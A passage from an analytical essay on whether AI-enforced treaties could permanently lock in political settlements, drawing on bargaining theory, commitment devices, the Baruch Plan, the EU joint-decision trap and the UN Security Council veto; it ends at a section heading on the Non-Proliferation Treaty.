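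It is unclear how much political change depends on leaders dying. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way, so an enforcer would not gain much just from being unable to die.

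New technology has often changed which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. An enforcer designed for today's weapons could be poorly suited to a world changed by later inventions. One reply is that a civilisation will eventually have discovered everything important, though that could take a long time. Another is that an institution with overwhelming force and any number of loyal AI systems would not lose power just because a new invention favoured another group's values.

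Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord put the risk that one would destroy humanity or permanently collapse civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is 1 in a million per year, slightly too high for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a million years. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do their global damage mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could get through a few years without sunlight on nuclear power. Machines also wouldn't catch diseases, though computer viruses might be a closer equivalent. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty at this stage of the argument. A hack that would cause only local trouble today could bring down everything in a world with a single enforcer.

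To stop people from building a rival force, the enforcer might assign a separate AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together could probably match or exceed the processing speed of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, and no government could have paid that for everyone. Computation has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, so watching everyone could become affordable within a few decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an enforcer would need to watch people so closely. It would mainly have to keep others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

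Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government that controls everything within its borders can still be attacked from outside. Responding to criticism on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, he accepts that military competition might keep the world changing, but gives three reasons it might not. A lead of a few months in advanced AI could be worth centuries of technological progress and leave one power in charge. The major powers might see that coming and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

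Karnofsky adds that even if competition continued, the results could be predictable, because the most ambitious and hardest-working beings might take over most of the galaxy, whatever anyone had wanted. He says he is far from confident in all of this. His essay also gives *AGI and Lock-in* little independent support, because he relies on informal notes by Riedel (*Value lock-in notes*, 2021), who later co-wrote that paper.

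Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. His main complaint is that immortality proves very little. Firms, cities and nations can live more or less forever, but their values change a lot. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots". Immortality doesn't let anyone take over, either. Until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs one power to suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects that power to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

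Old software usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though the stored file is unchanged. Similarly, resetting an AI enforcer to its original file preserves its goals but does not make them fit a changed world. To avoid becoming obsolete in this way, an institution might also have to keep the world from changing.

The prospect of meeting aliens in a billion years hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to sign a treaty. Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeover is more serious. If no single power ever dominates, a permanent settlement has to come from something else, and an agreement between rivals is one of the few candidates.

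### When the enforcer serves rivals

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three things that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between many states, and a strong advantage for defenders. An AI-enforced agreement could provide the coordination. A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* similarly argued that deals between powerful AI-equipped actors would greatly weaken evolutionary pressure, and that many of Hanson's predictions assume this pressure will continue.

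An agreement could end the competition that might otherwise undermine it, but this depends heavily on who signs. Suppose the members accept a limit of 3% growth a year, while an outsider one-tenth their combined size grows at 5%. The outsider would catch up in about 120 years. For the agreement to last longer, the members would have to restrain the outsider, bring it in or give up the limit.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. The joint army described earlier might qualify as such an institution if nearly every state joined and the army stayed stronger than any member. Matched growth would not qualify, because each state keeps its own forces.

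An enforcer serving rivals would also lack some advantages of one serving a dominant institution. A dominant institution can use slow and costly alignment methods because it can ban better AI. Rivals would keep improving their own AI unless the treaty stopped them, and each would fear falling behind if it complied. Freezing technology, the safest protection against drift, would require every party's consent. The parties would also compete over how to brief the reset copies, with each writing a history of the last 200 years that favored itself.

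Custody of the original AI is another problem for rivals. A single ruler can keep it in a vault, but a rival who held it could quietly replace it, so all of them would need copies or a shared vault that none could open alone. *Freeing Thucydides* mentions joint custody of an AI's weights as one option. If each side runs its own copy for long enough, the copies may come to interpret the terms differently. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central interpreter because separate parts of an institution with slightly different values could end up in conflict.

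One advantage of rivalry is that each government has good reason to look for faults that favour the other. A dictator's technicians, by contrast, might all overlook the same fault or be too frightened to report it. Rival governments have much less reason, however, to look for faults that favour them both at the expense of everyone else.

MacAskill notes that a balance of power could also last without a shared enforcer if defence remained much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but he thinks the distances between stars might give them a permanent one. Each state could then keep its initial share indefinitely, and the enforcer would mainly have to prevent cheating while the states divided up the shares.

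### How a short-lived arrangement could become permanent

An agreement could last indefinitely even if none of this is ready when it is signed. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

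It takes 17 such periods to pass a million years. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each one, their chance of getting through all of them is 0.9^17, or about 17%. But if they learn as they go, and the chance of failure halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never failing. The arrangement is likely to last indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough for the sum of all future risks to stay small. In that case, most of the danger comes early, when the arrangement is perhaps still easy to undo.

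Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons to expect gradual entrenchment. The parties could invest in stability in stages, put off deciding what to make permanent, and improve the technology along the way. They might also need more stability than they realise just to get through their own lifetimes. If AI made political and technological change happen 100 times faster, an arrangement would face as much upheaval in 10 years as it would now in 1,000. Many of the costs are fixed, such as the cost of setting up central enforcement of international agreements. Once the parties have paid them, making the agreement last ten or a hundred times longer may cost little more, though other costs could rise.

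Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because open societies keep getting chances to choose it, and a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it indefinite. The argument works only if escape is much rarer than entry. If an open world had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in world had the same chance of opening up again, the world would spend about half its time in each state. The claim that lock-in is permanent therefore has to rest on the premises about drift and disruption, because the passage of time does not support it.

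*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small treaties would grow into comprehensive ones, arguing that everyone would prefer a permanent settlement to one that left the balance of power open to challenge.

The worked example offers some support for the permanence. Suppose the treaty expires. B gets half of everything while it is in force, but A is much stronger by the time it ends and can leave B with only a tenth of whatever comes later. If f is the fraction of the total value that arrives before the treaty expires, B prefers signing to attacking now when

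50f + 10(1 − f) > 40,

so the treaty has to cover more than three-quarters of the value. For a dispute over a river or a province, a few decades might be enough. If the parties are dividing up the long-run future, hardly any of the value arrives in the first century, and B would have little reason to accept a treaty that lasted only that long.

A expects to grow, so it would choose a short treaty if B would accept one. A agrees to a permanent treaty only because B would otherwise attack while it still can. If neither side knew which of them would grow, both might want a permanent treaty as insurance.

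The example also gives no reason to expect small deals to spread to other subjects. Two states could permanently ban attacks on each other and still let their fishing quotas expire every five years, because a bad quota wouldn't leave either defenceless. *Freeing Thucydides* leaves open how many subjects the deals would cover. Parties that wanted to keep the future flexible could exclude culture and the spread of ideas, while parties with firm views on these would probably want to settle them too.

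## How the terms would be set, and who would be left out

An enforcer can hold states to an agreement, but the states still have to agree on its terms. Each state compares any offer with what it could get without a deal, so the terms depend heavily on how strong each state is when it signs.

### The balance of power at signing

In the worked example, a 20% chance of winning left B with a share between 10 and 30. Suppose B starts with that 20% chance but is growing, and would have an even chance of winning in twenty years. Under an ordinary treaty, B could then demand new terms, and A would have to offer at least 40 to avoid a war. If the treaty were permanent, B would still get between 10 and 30.

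It might seem that B should hold out for more because of its prospects, but A can see those prospects too. A can get 70 by attacking now and at most 60 by waiting, so it will attack unless B gives up its future gains. This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed. B has to choose between a war worth 10 and a permanent share of at most 30, and signing is the sensible choice. If B's growth would have come as a surprise to everyone, the terms will be just as low, because nobody will have taken it into account. (Bargaining changes if both sides know that either of them might grow.)

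Ordinary treaties give states some protection against very unequal terms, because a state with a bad deal has less to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived this from a model in which two states share the gains from cooperating, and cooperation ends for good once either notices the other cheating. Suppose the gains are 100 a year, a state that cheats gets 120 a year until the other notices, and each loses 10 a year once cooperation ends. Suppose both also discount the future at 5%, so that a gain counts for about 5% less with each year of delay. A state with a share of 50 will comply if the other side would notice cheating within about 12 years, while a state with a share of 10 will comply only if the other side would notice within about three.

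Faster detection therefore makes more unequal deals possible. If detection were instant, a state in this model would keep to any terms that were better for it than no deal. AI verification could let a strong state impose terms that would once have been too unfair to last.

### Why a durable deal can be harder to reach

Many scholars of international cooperation had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future. Fearon agreed that this makes a deal easier to keep, but pointed out that states first have to agree on its terms. If they expect a deal to last, they have more reason to hold out for better terms.

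In the bargaining stage of his model, each state prefers a different one of two possible deals. Both lose as long as they have no agreement, but each waits for the other to give in. The state that waits longer gains the difference between the two deals every year the agreement lasts. The table gives the value today of an extra 10 a year.

| Discount rate | For 10 years | For 100 years | For ever |
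|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 198 | 200 |
| 1% | 95 | 630 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 951 | 10,000 |

To a leader who discounts the future at 5% a year, a permanent deal is worth more than twice as much as a ten-year deal, but hardly more than one lasting a century. Making a century-long deal permanent matters much only to leaders who care about the distant future, such as those who discount at 0.1%. Few politicians seem to do so, though rulers who had stopped ageing might.

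Patience also makes waiting cheaper, since a benefit that arrives next year is worth almost as much as one that arrives now. Let d be the yearly difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the discount rate, with the yearly gains from cooperation counted as 1. If the two sides don't settle at once, the average wait is

d / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)).

In one of Fearon's illustrations, the better deal is 20% better than the worse one (d = 1 and both costs are 5). If leaders discount the future at 10%, they wait a year on average before agreeing. At a discount rate of 1%, they would wait ten years.

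By the same arithmetic, states have a reason to arm before they sign a permanent treaty. Suppose that weapons costing 100 would improve a state's bargaining position enough to win it an extra 10 a year. At a 5% discount rate, those gains would be worth 77 under a ten-year treaty, less than the weapons cost, but 200 under a permanent one. A permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could therefore make the race worse during negotiations.

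Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. When states can propose any division and know how much each values an agreement, most models predict that they will settle immediately. When they are unsure of this, some models predict long delays and others do not. His model also leaves out changes in the balance of power while the two sides wait. In an intelligence explosion, the state falling behind would lose too much power by holding out for ten years and would probably have to give in first. The main effect could then be worse terms for the weaker side, with little delay.

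Some evidence supports the trade-off. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades, both losing trade and investment as a result, while governments often agree quickly on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets. Fearon calls his assessment preliminary, partly because it is hard to measure how much leaders discount the future. He also notes that negotiations are a biased sample, because states rarely bargain seriously over deals they don't think they can enforce.

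The Cold War provides examples of both obstacles. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its territory, and Khrushchev did not believe an American envoy's assurance that they would not spy. Spy satellites later let the two countries monitor each other's missiles without inspectors, and they began to bargain seriously over limits. They then disagreed mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have. But Fearon doubts that poor monitoring was the main obstacle even in the 1950s. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles therefore had a reason to delay an agreement even if inspections improved.

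Fearon's emphasis on bargaining does not fit every subject. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions usually fail because of poor enforcement. Firms evade the sanctions, or governments stop applying them. An AI enforcer would help most in cases like these, where states can already agree on what to do.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission for an international Authority to control atomic energy. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the Authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, starting with the supply of uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that these rules would make verification fairly simple, because a country would be in breach merely by having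 its own enrichment plant.

Baruch wanted punishment for violations to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any penalty, including one against itself. Baruch proposed to remove that veto in atomic matters, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months. The State Department report on which he based the plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

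The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons first. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American proposals "one-sided" and aimed at a monopoly for one country. He objected that they put off the ban indefinitely, until the parties had worked out a broad system of controls. He also said no country could keep such a monopoly for ever.

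The Soviet Union was in much the same position as the weak but growing B. Baruch thought that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. If it had accepted his proposals, it would have had to stop work on a bomb while America still had its own. Even after America had disposed of its bombs, American scientists would have known from experience how to build more, and Soviet scientists could not have caught up through their own research. The Soviet Union also could not expect to win many votes. Ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without its veto, the Soviet Union would have had little protection against rulings by America's friends.

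The Baruch Plan might well have failed even with fairer terms. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the US administration had given up hope by mid-1946.

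A better enforcer would have eased American fears of Soviet cheating, but it would also have strengthened the Soviet Union's objection, because a disadvantage it could not escape would have been worse than one that might erode. The Soviet Union could refuse because America did not go to war to stop it from building a bomb, whereas in the example B signs only because A would attack. A rising state that doubts it will be attacked has good reason to wait.

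According to Zaidi and Dafoe, more atomic weapons add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, while there is no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being useful. If that is right, a state that accepted second place in AI could give up much more than the Soviet Union would have given up in 1946. Verification also seems harder for AI, so the stronger state would have more reason to insist on intrusive controls before it gave anything up.

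### When leaders bargain for themselves

Baruch told the commission that "the governments belong to the peoples". The example treats a state and its people as a single party, but leaders negotiate treaties, and terms that suit two leaders may be bad for almost everyone they govern.

The people of a country also have some bargaining power over their ruler, who needs them as workers and soldiers and has to worry that they might revolt. Suppose the country's income is 100, and a revolt to seize all of it has a 30% chance of success and costs each side 10. The people expect 20 from a revolt and the ruler expects 60, so a peaceful division gives the people between 20 and 40. Now suppose the ruler gets AI soldiers and police that would certainly defeat a revolt. The people would gain nothing by revolting, and the ruler would pay them at most 10 to avoid a revolt.

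Two rulers in this position could use a treaty to protect themselves. Each might worry that a revolution in the other's country would bring to power a government that rejected their deal, so they could agree that the enforcer would defend both regimes. Both rulers would gain, and nothing either did to his own people would breach the treaty. Even if the enforcer were perfectly impartial between the two rulers, it would still be defending each of them against his own people.

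Legislatures and elections can make this less likely. Baruch's offer was subject to America's constitutional processes, and the Senate affected what later presidents could agree to. In the test-ban talks that Fearon describes, senators would not accept a ban on all nuclear tests without inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets rejected such inspections. The two countries settled in 1963 for a ban that left out underground tests and didn't need inspectors.

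Domestic approval is a weaker safeguard when the public knows little about what its leaders are negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the atomic case that public opinion can favour cooperation but is poorly informed and easy to manipulate, and that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part. A government bargaining over AI weapons would have obvious reasons for secrecy. Even a well-informed vote protects only the people who can take part in it, so the citizens of a democracy could knowingly approve a deal that left the people of the other country permanently under a dictator.

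### Threats that have to be believed

Commitment technology would make threats credible too, and Leskelä warns that this could destroy a great deal of value by the standards of almost any set of goals. Credible threats could also change the terms of a settlement even if nobody carried them out.

In the earlier version of the example, where each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from war, and B's share can be anything from 40 to 60. If they split the difference, B gets 50. Now suppose A programs its weapons to destroy an additional 30 of what belongs to B if the talks fail, though A would lose an additional 5 by doing so. Without the program, B could have ignored the threat, because A's leaders would have no reason to accept that loss once the talks had failed. With it, B expects only 10 from a failure and A expects 35. B's possible share now runs from 10 to 65, and splitting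 the difference gives B 37.5, so A has gained 12.5 by making war worse for both sides.

B can do the same to A. If both build such systems, each expects 5 if the talks fail, and splitting the gains from agreement equally again gives them 50 each. But a failure would now destroy 90 instead of 20. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected loss rises from 1 to 4.5, so both would be better off if the technology did not exist.

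A state could also try to protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. Leskelä uses the example of a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws out the steering wheel. This works if the other driver sees it in time and can still turn, but if both have thrown out theirs, they crash.

The parties could ban such threats in the treaty, but the ban would apply only after they had signed. Anything a party had won by threats during the negotiations would already be part of the settlement, and the enforcer would protect it like any other term. Parties that care about other people would be especially vulnerable to threats. A ruler who doesn't mind if civilians die can threaten the civilians of a state that does mind. That state can't make an equivalent threat in return, so it could end up with worse terms.

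### Those who are not at the table

The people left out of a settlement may not even have a ruler at the talks to speak for them. Much of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Belgian Congo, and the Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have taken control of uranium supplies all over the world, including the Congo's. A Belgian chaired the Security Council meeting where Gromyko attacked the plan, but the Congolese had no delegate.

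A and B could similarly agree to divide something that belongs to C. If C's resources are worth 20, A and B have 120 to share, and both can end up with more than they would get from a fair deal. Bargaining prevents this only if C can make A and B worse off for doing it. Even states that take part in the negotiations may have little choice if the others can go ahead without them. During negotiations over the Single European Act of 1986, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of forming their own free-trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Fearon notes that a risk of exclusion makes states less willing to hold out. This can speed up an agreement, but it does so by weakening the states that the others don't need. If the great powers agreed to let nobody else build advanced AI, a small country might have to accept whatever they offered.

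People who don't exist yet have no bargaining power. Some of those who sign a treaty will care about their grandchildren, but discounting quickly reduces the weight they give to later generations. At 5% a year, a loss of 1,000 in a century counts for less than 8 today, so a leader who discounted at that rate would accept it for a gain of 8 now. If an enforcer kept the treaty in force, the people who suffered the loss could not get it changed. A short treaty can also harm future people, for example by using up a resource, but they can write their own rules when it ends.

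Animals can't negotiate either, so a settlement would protect them only if some of the parties cared about them. The same would be true of *digital minds*, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that have experiences of their own. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, a settlement could affect them more than anyone, because the parties might create them in enormous numbers. Such minds might include the AI copies that an enforcer would store, consult and reset. If those copies could suffer, the enforcement might be one of the worst things about the agreement. The parties would have a strong reason to decide that the copies could not suffer, because treating them well might make the enforcer more expensive or less reliable.

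It is a mistake to judge a settlement only by whether its signatories were willing, because they can all gain compared with having no deal while the total effect is bad. If A and B each gain 10 from an agreement that leaves everyone else worse off by 50 in total, neither has any reason to refuse it.

### What bargaining can still protect

War may be worse for the weaker side than an unequal bargain. B would have a 20% chance of winning a war and an 80% chance of losing everything. A guaranteed share of 20 is much better than that gamble, especially if B's people would face conquest or death after a defeat. People outside the negotiations also benefit from avoiding war, since a war between powers with advanced AI could kill many of them.

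A weak state may also need to settle before it becomes even weaker. If A gained a decisive strategic advantage, B could expect at most 10, or nothing if A would lose nothing by going to war. An enforceable deal made earlier could protect B, as long as A could not use its advantage to escape the enforcer.

Bargaining also lets parties with different values get more of what each cares about most. Suppose A mainly wants to preserve the Earth's wilderness and B mainly wants to settle other planets. A values control over the wilderness at 80 and the planets at 20, while B's values are the reverse. Dividing control of both equally gives each party 50, but giving A the wilderness and B the planets gives each 80. Leskelä notes that the lack of binding contracts can prevent gains from trade. A reliable enforcer could make trades like this possible over very long periods.

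Such trades could help some of those who are absent. A party that cares about animals could give up something else in return for a ban on cruel farming everywhere, and it might only have to give up a little if the other side was mostly interested in other things. This is an advantage over conquest by a single power that doesn't care about animals, which would leave nobody with anything to trade on their behalf.

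An agreement with more parties is more likely to include one that cares about a particular group. If each party has an independent 30% chance of caring, there is a 30% chance that a single ruler will care and an 83% chance that at least one of five signatories will. That signatory also needs enough bargaining power to trade concessions for the group's protection. Adding parties also makes it more likely that one of them wants to harm the group. If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of wanting this, there is a 23% chance that at least one does, and that signatory can offer concessions in exchange for the harm it wants.

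## How a bad settlement can hold even when its parties regret it

Terms that suited every party at signing may later suit none of them. Whether the parties can then get out of the agreement depends on what keeps its terms in place.

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. No driver could fix this alone, because anyone who switched sides before the others would soon crash. The government therefore had everyone switch on the same day, 3 September. After that, no driver had a reason to go back. Driving on the left had been a *poor equilibrium*, one that people can escape if they all change together.

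In an *enforced outcome*, something punishes anyone who departs from it. Suppose a machine had disabled every Swedish car that drove on the right. Agreeing on a date to switch sides would not have helped, because the machine would have disabled all the cars that morning. The drivers would have had to change the machine first, and they might not have been able to.

Escaping a poor equilibrium doesn't always require everyone to change strategy. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a "secret handshake" from evolutionary game theory. If a whole population follows a wasteful strategy, a few mutants can spread by copying it with outsiders and doing something better with each other. Similarly, if two hunters were enough to trap a stag, two of Rousseau's hunters could stop chasing rabbits and trap one together. An enforcer that watched every hunter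 could stop the pair as easily as the whole group.

### Why enforcement can uphold almost any terms

Two theoretical results suggest that bad agreements can also be stable under enforcement. The first is easiest to see in a game where A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

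Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so without enforcement both defect and get 1.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) let each player hand its decision to a device that can react to the device the other player chose. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights anyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets a payoff of 3. Neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other's lawyer would then fight too.

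Devices can also sustain much less attractive outcomes. The theorem shows that in every two-player game with a finite number of options, suitable devices can sustain any feasible average payoffs that meet one condition. Each player must get at least the payoff it could secure if the other tried to keep that payoff as low as possible. In this game, that minimum is 1.

In the proof, each player submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. If the plans differ, each player carries out its fallback action, chosen to keep the other's payoff as low as possible.

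Suppose the plan gives a one-third chance that both cooperate and a two-thirds chance that A defects while B cooperates. A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.8. The sum is 1.5, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.5. That is more than one third, so A defects and gets 5, while B cooperates and gets nothing. B would now prefer to defect, but its device has already committed it to cooperating.

By varying the odds, A and B can get any of these averages:

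| Chance that A defects alone | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 | 5.67 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

In the last row, A takes all the gains from the deal and B gets only what it would have had without it. Devices can also sustain (2, 2), which is worse for both than (3, 3). The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes the parties will choose. Kalai and colleagues note that the parties would have to coordinate on one, probably by talking first, and the terms would then depend on bargaining power.

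The commitments are voluntary, but one player's device can punish the other for refusing to use one. Suppose A could also bomb B, lowering the worst payoff A can force on B from 1 to −10. The theorem then also covers a plan in which A always defects and B always cooperates. B gets 0 from this plan, although it would have had 1 if neither side had been able to commit. Kalai and colleagues add that the result extends to more than two players if the others can coordinate to punish a player who refuses. A small state would then be sure only of what it could secure against all the others acting together.

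A designer could try to offer only devices that lead to good outcomes, and the paper mentions limiting them to efficient or fair outcomes. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary paper, proves that a designed protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. But every row of the table is efficient in this sense, including the one in which B gains nothing. Restricting the devices to fair outcomes would exclude that row, though someone would first have to decide what counts as fair.

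Kalai and colleagues studied what is mathematically possible and left open which devices could exist in real life. Computer programs that can read each other come fairly close to such devices. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to programs that hold private information and can commit to revealing it under certain conditions. If AI makes such commitments practical, it could help states reach efficient deals, but those deals could still be very unequal.

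The other result is about groups whose members do the punishing themselves. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that a rule can be stable if members punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. The punishment has to be harsh enough to deter them, but the rule doesn't have to benefit anybody, so the same mechanism can sustain cooperation or a burdensome and useless habit.

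In a simple example, ten states each spend 2 a year on a pointless ceremony. If a state skips the ceremony, or fails to punish another state for skipping it, the other nine each make that state lose 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Punishing an offender costs each punisher only 0.1. Every state therefore holds the ceremony and is ready to punish, and together they waste 20 a year.

The ceremony is still a poor equilibrium, because the ten states could agree to stop both the ceremony and the punishments on the same day, though the first to suggest it might be punished. Human punishment also tends to weaken on its own, because people who obey a rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that this disadvantage is smaller when offences are rare, because punishers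 then have little to do. An AI enforcer wouldn't have the problem, because it would not be competing with anyone who avoided the work.

### When a good deal turns bad

Suppose A and B avoid all of these traps and agree to cooperate, which gives them 3 each. Either would get 5 by defecting alone, so any penalty above 2 is enough to hold them to the deal. To be safe, they set it at 4.

Conditions then change, and B's payoff from complying falls to −2 a year. Leaving would give B 1 without the penalty but gives −3 with it, so B stays. A penalty of 2.5 would have protected the original deal and would now let B leave, so B is trapped by the extra penalty that made the deal safer at signing.

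B's consent protected it only at signing, when it could refuse any deal worth less than 1. B's later regret doesn't show that signing was a mistake. Suppose B had seen a 30% chance of this change and expected whichever situation came about to last. Signing would then have been worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 on average, which is better than 1. A sensible government could accept those odds, and its successors might have to live with the result.

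If the change hurt A as well, the two could end the agreement by mutual consent, provided the enforcer allowed it. But suppose A still gets 3 from the deal and would get only 1 without it. Ending it would cost A 2 and gain B 3, so B could pay A something between 2 and 3 to agree, and both would be better off. In practice, parties often fail to make such trades.

### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, kept policies that many of its members disliked. His explanation depends on what happens when the members fail to agree.

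Before a joint system exists, parties that fail to agree remain free to act alone, so requiring unanimity protects each of them from having to join on terms worse than independence. Once the system is running, failure to agree leaves the existing policy in place, so the same requirement lets a single member who likes that policy preserve it against all the others.

The European Community's farm policy is an example. High guaranteed prices led farmers to produce far more than people wanted to buy. Europeans paid for this through higher food prices and again through taxes to buy, store and dispose of the surplus. West Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it received, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers and had accepted the farm policy in exchange for a common market for its industry. Like everyone else, the Germans badly underestimated how the costs would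 grow. By the time they found out, they could not change the policy without the consent of governments that still benefited from it.

In theory, the losers could have bought the winners out. According to Scharpf, this often fails because some losses, such as a loss of sovereignty, are hard to put a price on. The costs of a reform may also be certain while its benefits are vague. When several members would gain from reform, each would like the others to pay for it. The winners may also doubt that the payments will continue. An AI enforcer could make some reforms easier by guaranteeing those payments.

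Scharpf noticed that joint systems also tend to block reform of their own rules. In the 1970s, the West German federal government needed the consent of the Länder, the regional governments, for urgent measures against unemployment and inflation. It usually got it by giving them more money or more control. Its share of total tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. A long confrontation over the decision-making rules might eventually have helped the federal government, but it always had a more pressing problem.

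Members can sometimes escape the trap by threatening to leave, as Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher did to win significant changes. The threat is less convincing from a country known to depend on the Community. Otherwise, Scharpf thought, change would require a shock from outside or a dramatic decline in the system's performance. He did not think the trap was inescapable, and in 1992 the Community cut some of its guaranteed farm prices and compensated farmers directly.

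That reform took place in an organisation whose members could still credibly threaten to leave, and Britain eventually left. Scharpf excluded groups that are easy to leave from his theory, because their members are not really trapped. An AI-enforced agreement could trap its members, since its purpose may be to make leaving impossible. Three existing settlements show what can happen when those who benefit from the terms can block changes to them.

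### Permanent seats on the UN Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 made five countries permanent members of the Security Council and gave each a veto over the Council's main decisions. Many smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference, but the great powers would not join without the veto. The UN has since grown from 51 members to 193, and many of the newer members were colonies when the founders allocated the seats.

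Article 108 of the UN Charter requires an amendment to win the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each permanent member can therefore block the loss of its own seat. The only enlargement of the Council, adopted in 1963 and in effect since 1965, added four elected seats. Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and African states have campaigned for permanent seats for decades, but the same five countries still hold them all.

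States have changed much more through practice. The Charter requires the concurring votes of the permanent members for important decisions, but in 1946 the Council began to treat an abstention as something less than a veto. The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991, both without an amendment, so the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members. In 1950, after Soviet vetoes had blocked the Council during the Korean War, the General Assembly gave itself a procedure for recommending collective action when the Council was deadlocked.

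Some provisions of the UN Charter have fallen out of use but remain in the text. Two articles exempt certain measures against the enemy states of the Second World War from the usual limits on force, although the General Assembly declared these clauses obsolete in 1995.

An enforcer that applied the UN Charter's 1945 text literally would block Security Council resolutions whenever a permanent member abstained, and would have no seat for Russia. An enforcer could instead take later practice into account, as the Vienna Convention requires. But such practice can develop only if somebody departs from the text and nobody stops them. If an enforcer had blocked the first resolution on which a permanent member abstained, the practice of allowing abstentions would not have developed.

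### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

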